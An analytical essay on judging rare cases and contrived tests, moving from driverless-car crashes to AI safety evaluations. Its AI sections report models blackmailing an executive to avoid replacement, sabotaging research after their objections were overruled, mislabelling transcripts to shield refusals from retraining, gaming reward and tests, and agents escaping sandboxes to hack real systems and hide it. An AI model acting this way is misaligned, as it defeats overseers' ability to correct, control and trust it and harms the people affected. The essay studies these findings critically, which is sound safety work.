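Yudkowsky's dialogue puts more weight on the search than on the hostility of the person searching. Imagine a program that writes many draft answers and submits the one with the highest score. One draft in a million exploits a fault in the scoring and beats every honest answer:

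| Drafts compared | Chance of submitting an answer that exploits the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Nobody has attacked anything here, and the frequency of bad drafts never changed. The program simply compared enough of them.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which is roughly that a measure stops being reliable when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. One is extremal Goodhart, in which choosing options with very high scores leads to conditions where the score is no longer related to the real goal in the same way.

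One cause is a measure that was only ever an approximation. Suppose the true value of an answer is

value = score − score²/100

and that every answer in testing scored 10 or less. At a score of 10 the value is 9, so the score looks like an excellent measure. At 50 the value peaks at 25, at 100 it is zero, and at 200 it is −200. Another cause is a change in how the world or the instrument works beyond some point. A wind gauge may read correctly up to the speed it was built for and too low above that, so its highest readings understate the danger.

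Both relationships can look sound over a long record of moderate scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Depending on that tail, pushing the measure too far may merely stop helping or may do harm. Ordinary operation seldom produces large gaps, so its records contain little evidence about them.

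*Edge instantiation*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, applies this to an AI system that tries to maximise something. In its example, each patch removes one extreme solution but leaves another available. The system's owner tells it to fill a cauldron, and it floods the building because its instructions imply that 4,000 buckets of water are better than four. When the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. When the owner then gives it full marks for any cauldron that contains four buckets, it keeps refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

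The cauldron is imaginary, and the article presents the general problem as a hypothesis, but small versions of it have occurred. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, repeatedly caught fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A language model trained largely to imitate human writing is less like the cauldron-filler, though further training for high scores increases the resemblance.

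A weak system may behave normally only because it cannot find extreme options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider extremal Goodhart hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more capable. Developers should therefore distrust an old failure rate when the new version searches more options, has more tools or receives more training against the same score.

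### The argument for assuming the worst

Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends what computer security experts call the security mindset. He distinguishes it from ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. An ordinary paranoid worried that thieves might read a password file encrypts the file and hides the key. A better designer doesn't assume that the file will stay unread, and stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but cannot turn back into one.

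An unlikely example can still reveal a false belief about a system. Some companies used to send email from donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then a man registered the domain and began receiving replies that included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Before that happened, a manager could have said that nobody would bother to register the domain, and might have been right that it was unlikely. Yudkowsky's expert would answer that the example had already shown the assumption about replies to be false. Other things may go wrong for the same reason, and nobody has estimated their probability.

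Feynman made much the same point about the damaged O-rings on the shuttle. In Tempe, the corresponding assumption was that an object's past movements stop mattering when its classification changes. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history. That helps with jaywalkers and anything else that is hard for the car to identify, so no one has to estimate how common each case is.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI that might improve itself overnight. When a colleague told him this was unlikely, he replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess, because they could make the system stop and wait for approval whenever it had improved by more than a set amount. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that this way of thinking matters most for systems too new to have established practices to copy.

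Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, agrees with part of this but argues that researchers run together several different reasons for assuming the worst. He had recently caught himself doing it. Each reason calls for a different reply to someone who says that a scenario is far-fetched:

- **Something is optimising against the designers.** The scenario is unusual among all possible actions, but a capable opponent will select it anyway.
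- **Most of the possibilities are bad.** The scenario is not far-fetched at all, and the two sides should argue about its frequency.
- **A general solution would be useful.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that survives the assumption also works in easier conditions.
- **Effort does the most good there.** A researcher can accept that a scenario is unlikely and still work on it because the work would make more difference.
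- **Many unlikely failures add up.** Each scenario probably won't happen, but there may be a hundred like it, as with Koopman's rare surprises.
- **People plan too optimistically.** Their estimates of what could go wrong are probably too low in general.

The argument about effort depends on Shlegeris's assumption that the chance of success rises slowly at first as safety work accumulates, then quickly, then slowly again. If the curve is logistic, a small amount of work raises the chance of success in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the current chance. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore concentrate on scenarios worse than the one they expect, but the argument gives them no reason to consider those scenarios more likely.

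Ignoring how often a case ordinarily occurs is justified only when an opponent is searching for such cases. Shlegeris gives the example of the procedure that trains neural networks, which can produce a dangerous AI system but isn't an opponent searching for one. If half of the systems it might produce were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, so it matters how common dangerous systems are, not just whether any exist. But once training has produced a dangerous system that searches for ways around its overseers, that system is an opponent, and blocking only some of those ways achieves little.

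### Cost and other objections

Bruce Schneier, the security expert who popularised the term "security mindset", also criticises worst-case thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he complains that it counts the possible harm but leaves out the drawbacks of preventing it. It also requires proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can supply, and it can support opposite policies. For example, when volcanic ash from Iceland spread over Europe in 2010, allowing flights might have caused a crash, but grounding them might have kept donated organs from reaching patients in time.

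Schneier was writing mainly about terrorism, and the objection about cost is weaker when a precaution costs little. Storing hashes instead of passwords costs almost nothing. Making a car brake hard for every unidentified object would have much greater drawbacks, including some rear-end collisions. Schneier also thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. By that principle, a company that wants to open freeways to driverless cars has the burden of proof.

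Worst-case thinking also has no stopping rule. Yudkowsky writes that someone with a security mindset will never be entirely relaxed about the argument that a system is safe. Cryptographers can stop because they specify what an attacker can do. For instance, the attacker may read every message but may not perform more computation than a stated limit. Without such limits, an AI developer who assumes the worst can always think of another attacker to consider.

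When nothing is optimising against the designers, the ordinary frequency of a case is still the right starting point. A child who runs out from behind a rock is not trying to exploit weaknesses in the car's sensors. Yudkowsky's argument therefore does little to answer the objection that Goodall's tunnel case is rare, though it does apply to the traffic cone. Language models fall between these examples because some users search for harmful outputs but most do not, so a developer needs separate estimates for the two groups.

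In a comment on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, a researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions also objected that most such assumptions make the problem impossible to solve. He did not expect available techniques to make a language model withstand every attack, and thought that even a fairly restricted attacker would be too strong. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments with present systems would hold for much more advanced ones.

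### Does alignment training carry over?

Later experiments give that hope mixed support. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for a security class. Training on insecure code had affected behavior far beyond coding, in a way that testing the model's code would not have revealed.

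Good behaviour can carry over too. Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training older Claude models on ethical advice improved their conduct in very different test scenarios. Training on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits. A developer who relied on that test alone would have measured how well the model handled familiar cases. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

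Developers can look for this difference before release by excluding one type of situation from training and then testing the model on it. Suppose a model fails in one of every 10,000 familiar cases and one of every 100 excluded cases. If a tenth of future cases are as unfamiliar as the excluded ones, the developer should expect an overall failure rate of about one in 900, roughly eleven times the rate in familiar cases.

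## Judging contrived tests of AI models

Critics often object that the situations in contrived tests of AI models, such as the blackmail experiments, are rare. As with trolley cases, whether this is a good objection depends on what the researchers claim to have learned.

### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company. An agent is a model that can use software tools to take actions, such as sending messages, rather than only answer questions. In the main version, the researchers instructed the model to serve American interests. It then read emails revealing that the company was abandoning that goal and that an executive called Kyle would replace the model later that day with one that shared the company's new outlook. The emails also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Neither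 its instructions nor the emails told the model to blackmail Kyle.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80 and GPT-4o in 15. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave. They also closed off harmless options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's possible successors agreed with him. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, pointed out in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the model could still accept being replaced.

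Anthropic wrote that the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in the real world, and that it knew of no such behaviour in actual use. But it expected the risk of something similar to grow as companies used agents for more kinds of work.

The researchers also varied the model's reasons for blackmail:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
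| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

The last column is a control condition, which leaves out the suspected cause. The models still learned about the affair but had no reason to use it, and none blackmailed anyone. The models differed in the middle column. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle only when its goal conflicted with the company's, whereas Claude Opus 4 usually did so even when its replacement had the same goals. Explicitly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

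### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe impressed researchers by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs.

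Summerfield and colleagues find similar anecdotes in AI research. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had lied to a worker it hired online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

This criticism applies less to the full blackmail study, which reports rates over 100 runs and includes a control. Another of their objections does apply. Because the researchers blocked the alternatives and pressured the model, the study reveals little about how often a model would blackmail anyone in a less contrived situation. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, but many people who read the headlines probably took 96% as a forecast.

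They also ask for controls that test more ordinary explanations. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them. A model told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down may also waver because its instructions conflict. To show that shutdown matters, researchers would have to compare this case with an equally contradictory but harmless pair of instructions.

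The blackmail study's control shows that a motive was necessary, but not why the model acted on it. Anthropic concedes that the prompts put the important facts unusually close together, and the model may have inferred from this that it was supposed to use the affair. Placing the same facts among hundreds of routine emails would help test this.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. Anthropic's later explanation partly fits this comparison. The company traced Claude's blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

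Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, accepts that the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but does not think this excuses the behavior. Anthropic trains its models not to blackmail people even in strange situations, so a single case shows that the training failed. Like Keeling's motorcyclist, the case serves as a counterexample rather than as evidence of how often such cases occur.

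Some researchers argue that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues reject this because people who let the importance of an outcome affect how they read the evidence are prone to groupthink. Price's argument about the Challenger launch seems to conflict with theirs, but the two are compatible if developers estimate a risk separately from deciding what to do about it. A developer can honestly put the chance of a failure at 1% and still delay a release because the failure would be terrible.

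### From the test to a real harm

One critic replied to Hubinger on an online forum that the main problem was the lack of a clear path from the test to a real harm. Such a path has four steps:

1. Some situation arises in reality.
2. The model receives inputs much like those in the test.
3. It responds as it did in the test.
4. Its response does harm in that situation.

The blackmail study is vague about the first step because it is hard to say what real situation would correspond to such an odd story.

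The critic then rewrote the story around a change companies often make, switching a product feature from one developer's model to another's. He also made the staff more professional and the change less rushed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in only one of 30 runs, but in about half of them it tried to subvert the change, for instance by inventing technical problems. The critic found this more alarming than the original result because it was easier to imagine happening.

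An important sentence in the instructions told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. After the critic deleted this sentence from one version of the new story, the model never tried to protect itself in ten runs. If the true rate had still been one half, this result would have had a 0.1% chance. Yet the original story produced blackmail even without the sentence. A company worried about the rewritten case could search its own prompts for similar wording, which is much easier than guessing how often an executive with a secret will replace an AI model.

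Another defense of contrived tests is that real use is often strange too. Programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same instructions until every test passes. Some businesses write prompts full of capital letters and warnings. Software faults can trap a model in repetitive reasoning while it still has access to its tools. Models have also rejected the current date as false, and a model that treats its surroundings as suspect may treat a real request as fiction.

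These examples justify testing models under pressure, without supervision and with faulty information. They don't make the story of Kyle's affair any more likely, and they point more to accidents than to deliberate betrayal.

Monitoring better shows how often agents misbehave. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%. At a million responses a day, those rates would allow up to 100 attempts and two dishonest responses, not counting any the monitors missed.

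Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a simpler kind of test, in which researchers describe a dilemma in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. Some of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour used multiple-choice questions of this kind. In one example, the model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and asked whether it will secretly copy itself. A real agent might find the same news in an email about a product upgrade, among unrelated messages. It would also have tools and memory, and could act over many steps without anyone listing its options.

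A questionnaire given to a model predicts how an agent built on it will behave only if the model's answers match what it does in real situations and when software runs it as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers match what the model does as an agent, though they call their evidence preliminary. Part of their evidence is that models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents.

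They cite the blackmail study as support because its agents misbehaved even though users' requests were harmless. But their argument also counts somewhat against the study. Its main experiments supplied the emails as structured text, with the decisive facts close together, so they only partly reproduced an agent's working conditions.

### When a model recognises the test

An unrealistic test can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. (Summerfield and colleagues object to some uses of the term, because a model that can tell test transcripts from real ones does not necessarily apply this to its own situation.)

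Anthropic added a notice to the blackmail scenario asking Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or in real use. The results of 500 runs were:

| Model's stated conclusion | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Real use | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

The model may have behaved better because it thought it was being tested. If so, a more realistic scenario would have produced more blackmail. But the researchers didn't control whether the model in each run concluded that the scenario was real, so something else may have made it more likely both to call the scenario real and to blackmail Kyle. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what determines its actions.

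*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect because the experiment changed the awareness directly. It isn't conclusive, since Xun and colleagues found that altering a model's internal activity can disturb other things as well.

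The size of the effect seems to vary. Upstox reports that Anthropic found a moderate effect in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this hid important problems.

Anyone who dismisses a 96% blackmail rate because the model may have recognised the scenario as a story should be equally wary of a 0% rate, since the model may have recognised it as a test. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle whether it did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its Astra model can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

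### Newer models and new scenarios

Some newer models almost never fail the original test. In 2026, independent researchers ran it on 22 models, with 100 runs for each condition. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, even when told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 resorted to blackmail in 94% of runs under the standard instructions. Anthropic attributes its models' improvement to changes in training, but a 0% blackmail rate on a well-known test is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had a 0% rate, sometimes identified the scenario as a test.

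Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures. They invented workplaces, had an AI auditor play the human characters, and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, a model worked on a fictional research project after its ethical objections had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change, and ten other models made none in 200 combined runs, though most sometimes intervened openly without permission.

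In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up a file that showed a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. This scenario seems much closer to ordinary office work than the story of Alex. In a third scenario, when Claude Opus 4.5 found that its emails to outsiders were blocked, it coached a frightened employee to raise a misleading safety claim with researchers at other companies.

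The failure rates don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for failures and developed each scenario mainly against a few models. Even no failures in twenty runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

A fourth experiment has the cleanest control. Models read 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "no". When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When they told it that developers would use the wrong label this way, it gave the wrong label in only 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the stated consequence.

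Wording mattered here too. A stricter definition of compliance cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, although the model then usually gave no valid label. A company that uses models to grade other models can avoid mentioning what the labels are for, tighten its definitions and give the grading model a way to decline.

### What agents did to real systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on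 dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

OpenAI identifies cheating as a main cause, since the agents were looking for answers to the test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anthropic's researchers had to write emails to close off Alex's legitimate options, but OpenAI's test may have closed off its agents' legitimate options by accident, because some of the tasks may have had no known solution.

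Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that some tried to conceal their behaviour and others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one run, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

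Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a review of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of finding any.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

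Unlike a model that sees through a test, Claude Mythos 5 mistook reality for an exercise. This makes the comparison with an actor less reassuring, because a model that believes it is playing a part can still do real damage if its tools are connected to the real world.

The public record of such events is incomplete, so a critic who says that no agent has ever done something can claim only that nobody has reported it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already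 shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

Incidents have also occurred outside the AI companies' own tests. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free graph-drawing library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into reversing the decision. METR's list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to deceive people about it.

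### Which predictions came true

The blackmail study's broad warning was right. Agents from more than one developer have knowingly exceeded their authority to reach a goal, sometimes after noting that they probably shouldn't, and some have hidden what they did. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer even resembles mild blackmail. But as companies gave agents more to do, some incidents were likely to fit a warning this broad.

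The details of the study were a poor guide to the incidents described here. No agent in these incidents blackmailed anyone to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic saw no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. Experiments with a single agent called Alex also did not indicate that agents working on separate tasks would share their discoveries on a message board.

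The blackmail rates did not correspond to real incidents either. Anthropic knew of no real case when Claude Opus 4 scored 96%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% in the independent study but knowingly continued an attack on a real company. A low score on one contrived test is weak evidence about a different kind of misconduct.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that the harm can be real. They cannot be used to estimate how often customers' agents misbehave, because both companies were running their models without the usual safeguards and asking them to hack.

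### Questions to ask of a contrived test

José Orallo, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Transformer that finding a prompt that produces bad behaviour is not enough, and that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. A reader can start with three narrower questions.

One way to judge a contrived test is to ask which real situation it represents, and to describe that situation by its features rather than the test's plot. For the blackmail study, these might be an agent with a firm goal, access to sensitive information, no legitimate way to succeed and nobody checking its actions. A company can look for that combination in its own systems, and OpenAI's hacking test had most of these features. If the researchers cannot name any real situation, their test may still refute a claim that the model would never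 behave that way, but it gives a company little reason to change how it uses the model.

Researchers can find out which details a result depends on by changing one at a time. If the behaviour disappears when they delete a sentence, how often it occurs in practice depends on how often real prompts contain something similar. If the behaviour persists after they remove the strangest parts of the story, calling the story unrealistic becomes a weak objection. The critic who rewrote the blackmail scenario found both results within a few days.

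If a model misbehaves just as often in the control condition, where the supposed cause is absent, the researchers have probably misidentified the cause, or the model has misunderstood the task. Anthropic allowed for this in its most extreme scenario, where a model could let Kyle die by cancelling an emergency alert. It excluded every model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of control runs, in which the model had no conflict with Kyle.

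## Choosing a response and recording the reasons

When nobody can give a good reason to dismiss a case, a company has to decide how to respond. It can design for the case, keep its system away from it, add a fallback that covers many cases at once, monitor for it, or accept it openly.

The driverless taxi fleet described earlier makes 26 million trips a year and causes an expected 2.6 deaths a year by derailing trains at railway crossings. At £2 million per death prevented, preventing them all would be worth £5.2 million a year.

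Designing for the case could mean adding a rule that a car enters a railway crossing only when there is room for it on the far side. This approach works well when engineers can describe the case exactly and the sensors can detect it. The rule wouldn't help a car that breaks down on the tracks.

The company could instead narrow the operating domain by routing cars around crossings. If 2% of trips use a crossing and each detour takes three minutes, passengers lose 26,000 hours a year. At £20 an hour, that time is worth £520,000, a tenth of the value of preventing the deaths. The company can introduce detours overnight, and they protect people even if nobody knows why cars stop on the tracks. They don't help when a child runs into the road, because that could happen on any street.

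A general fallback is a response, such as stopping and calling a remote operator, that a car uses in any situation its software cannot handle. It suits Koopman's thousands of rare surprises, but a car that always responds by stopping will sometimes stop on a railway crossing.

Monitoring makes sense when the frequency of a case is uncertain and the case has harmless warning signs. The company would wait about 38 years on average for a derailment, but if cars stop on the tracks 1,000 times for every derailment, it would see about 26 stops a year and could act on those.

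Finally, the company may find that every remedy costs more than it is worth. To accept the risk openly, it would publish its estimate, name whoever approved the decision and say what would change that decision. Train passengers, who never agreed to share the risks of driverless taxis, could then object. If the company dismissed the case in private, they would bear the same risk without a chance to object.

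These options work best together. The company could start the detours tomorrow, count stops on the tracks, and reopen the crossings once its new rule has worked for long enough.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

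The fallback was to pull over, which, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. He suspects that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic influenced the design.

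Cruise (2024) released an investigation by a law firm, along with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent's explanation of the second movement has five steps:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could see only the woman's raised leg.
2. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software's response to this side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane.
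4. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop.
5. The car stopped when its wheel sensors disagreed, because the woman's body was resisting its movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

A side camera showed her legs the whole time. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

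It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. According to Exponent's summary, it may not have been able to, but Koopman cites a calculation in the same analysis to argue that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At that moment she was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. With the tyre grip assumed in the earlier braking example, it would have needed 4.2 metres to stop, leaving under 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond.

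The car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A car that obeys this rule has more time to react to many surprises, and its engineers don't need to estimate how often another driver will knock someone into its path.

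The day after the crash, California regulators asked Cruise why its car had not anticipated the first collision. In messages transcribed by Luu, one employee called the regulators "a little unrealistic" and another complained of "insane hypotheticals", although the collision had already happened. The employees had a point about the first collision, since few engineers would plan for a pedestrian tumbling over the roof of a neighbouring car.

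But the defect in the fallback didn't depend on that strange sequence of events. According to the recall report, it affects collisions with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and someone could be there after tripping. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year would involve 32,000 to 320,000 such collisions.

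Engineers asked that day whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. The chief executive called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer kept the cars running because of the fleet's overall record. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of such injuries at about one per million miles. The record was far too short to show that such accidents were extremely rare. Cruise did not stop its driverless cars until October 26, after California had suspended its permit.

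Cruise had reasoned differently after one of its cars ran into the back of a bus, causing minor damage and no injuries. The company wrote in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that it did not expect such a crash "under any conditions", so a single incident deserved immediate study. The same reasoning applies to a car driving off with a person under it.

Cruise changed the collision software so that the car would have stayed still in this accident. Koopman recommends a broader rule, under which a car does not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath. He would have the car wait briefly for a remote operator, and in this case operators connected within about five seconds. If a fleet had 1,000 collisions and waited two minutes after each, it would block lanes for about 33 hours in total. That delay seems worth accepting to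 prevent even one dragging, though a blocked lane can also delay an ambulance.

Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings against the company are therefore the easiest to believe.

### Fixing one case or teaching a general disposition

AI developers face a similar choice between correcting one failure and changing how a model behaves more generally. After the blackmail experiments, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

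The first approach used invented scenarios much like the tests. In each one, a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and resisted using it. The second approach used conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

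| Training data | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the model resisting | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Training on the advice worked about as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also carried over better to a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, where the model trained on advice scored best overall among the models compared, while training on test-like scenarios brought no improvement.

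Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained differently.

These results support using dilemmas in training even when users rarely face them. The power grid question is useful because answering it well requires reasons that also apply to other questions, such as respect for human oversight.

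The dilemmas alone were not enough. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 19%. Roff's objection that designers would have to specify the right answers beforehand therefore still has some force. A collection of trolley cases might teach a model very little if the answers were poor or gave survey results instead of reasons.

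The experiments covered only a few kinds of misconduct, mostly in small and medium-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Better values also cannot make up for missing information. A car designed to protect pedestrians would still have dragged the woman if it lacked the information that she was there.

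### What the safety standards require

Two vehicle standards describe how to keep track of such decisions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Cruise's fallback is an example, because the software ran as written and still misclassified the collision.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level by improving the design or restricting its use. They must also look for unknown ones through testing, simulation and driving until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The search continues after release because the public will find scenarios that the engineers missed. A rare case that someone has already described therefore belongs in the known group, and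 engineers can't excuse ignoring it by saying they didn't expect it.

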